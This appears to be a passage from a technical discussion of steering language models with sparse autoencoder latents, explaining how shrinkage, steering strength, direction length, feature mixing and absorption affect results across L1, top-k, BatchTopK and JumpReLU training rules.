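AxBench and Wang et al. steer by adding αm·d, where α is the steering factor, m is the latent's highest value and d is its direction. This step doesn't use the encoder, so shrinkage affects it only through m. If shrinkage lowers m from 10.5 to 10.0, raising α from 2.0 to 2.1 still adds 21 units. A search over only six factors may miss the best strength, but this could happen with either type of SAE.

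Clamping depends slightly more on the latent's own value, but Jørgensen and Hansen clamp latents to values from 100 to 575, so half a unit of shrinkage would make little difference. Shrinkage matters more when the experimenter multiplies the current value. Tripling a latent at 3.0 adds 6.0, but if shrinkage has reduced it to 2.5, tripling it adds 5.0. If the L1 penalty has pushed the latent to zero, multiplying it adds nothing. The confidence measure multiplies a latent by ten, so shrinkage could affect which L1 latents it selects, though not how well those latents steer afterwards.

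The length of the direction also matters if the experimenter adds a fixed multiple of d. L1 SAEs trained with Anthropic's April 2024 recipe can have directions of different lengths, and a direction twice as long changes the model's activations by twice as much. Wang and colleagues avoid this by scaling every direction to length 1. How the strength is set can change results even within one architecture. In a search over steering settings for top-k SAEs, *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) got the best average ratings when the strength was proportional to the size of the activations, while a fixed strength more often produced large changes in the text.

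With a well-chosen strength, the training rule should therefore affect steering mainly through the directions it produces. In one experiment, Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with a weak L1 penalty and applied a top-k rule only when they used it. This sometimes reconstructed better than training with a stronger penalty to reach a similar L0. Switching the rule after training changes which latents are active but not the decoder directions, so adding one of those directions at a given strength would have exactly the same effect on the model under either rule.

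Changing the steering strength cannot correct a wrong direction. Suppose a latent's direction has a component of 0.95 along the intended concept and 0.31 along an unrelated one. Adding 20 units of it adds 19 of the first and about 6 of the second, and the ratio is the same at any strength. In *Sparse but Wrong*, latents' directions became more similar to one another at high L0, and much more so in BatchTopK SAEs than in JumpReLU SAEs. Such similarity can be a sign that latents mix several features, so this is some evidence that training rules differ in how much mixing they produce.

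*Look Before You Steer* (2026) uses the arrangement of the directions to try to predict how easily a latent steers. The approach was developed with Gemma Scope's JumpReLU SAEs and gave a qualitatively different result for a BatchTopK SAE on Qwen3-8B. The paper attributes the difference to BatchTopK training, which is possible, but the language model also differed, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the training rule.

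Feature absorption should harm steering less than probing or ablation. A latent for female words that fails to fire on "Lily" is a worse detector, but its direction may still represent female words in general, and the experimenter can add that direction to any token. This could help explain why L1 SAEs steered about as well as top-k SAEs here, despite having the most absorption in SAEBench. Wang and colleagues did not test this explanation.
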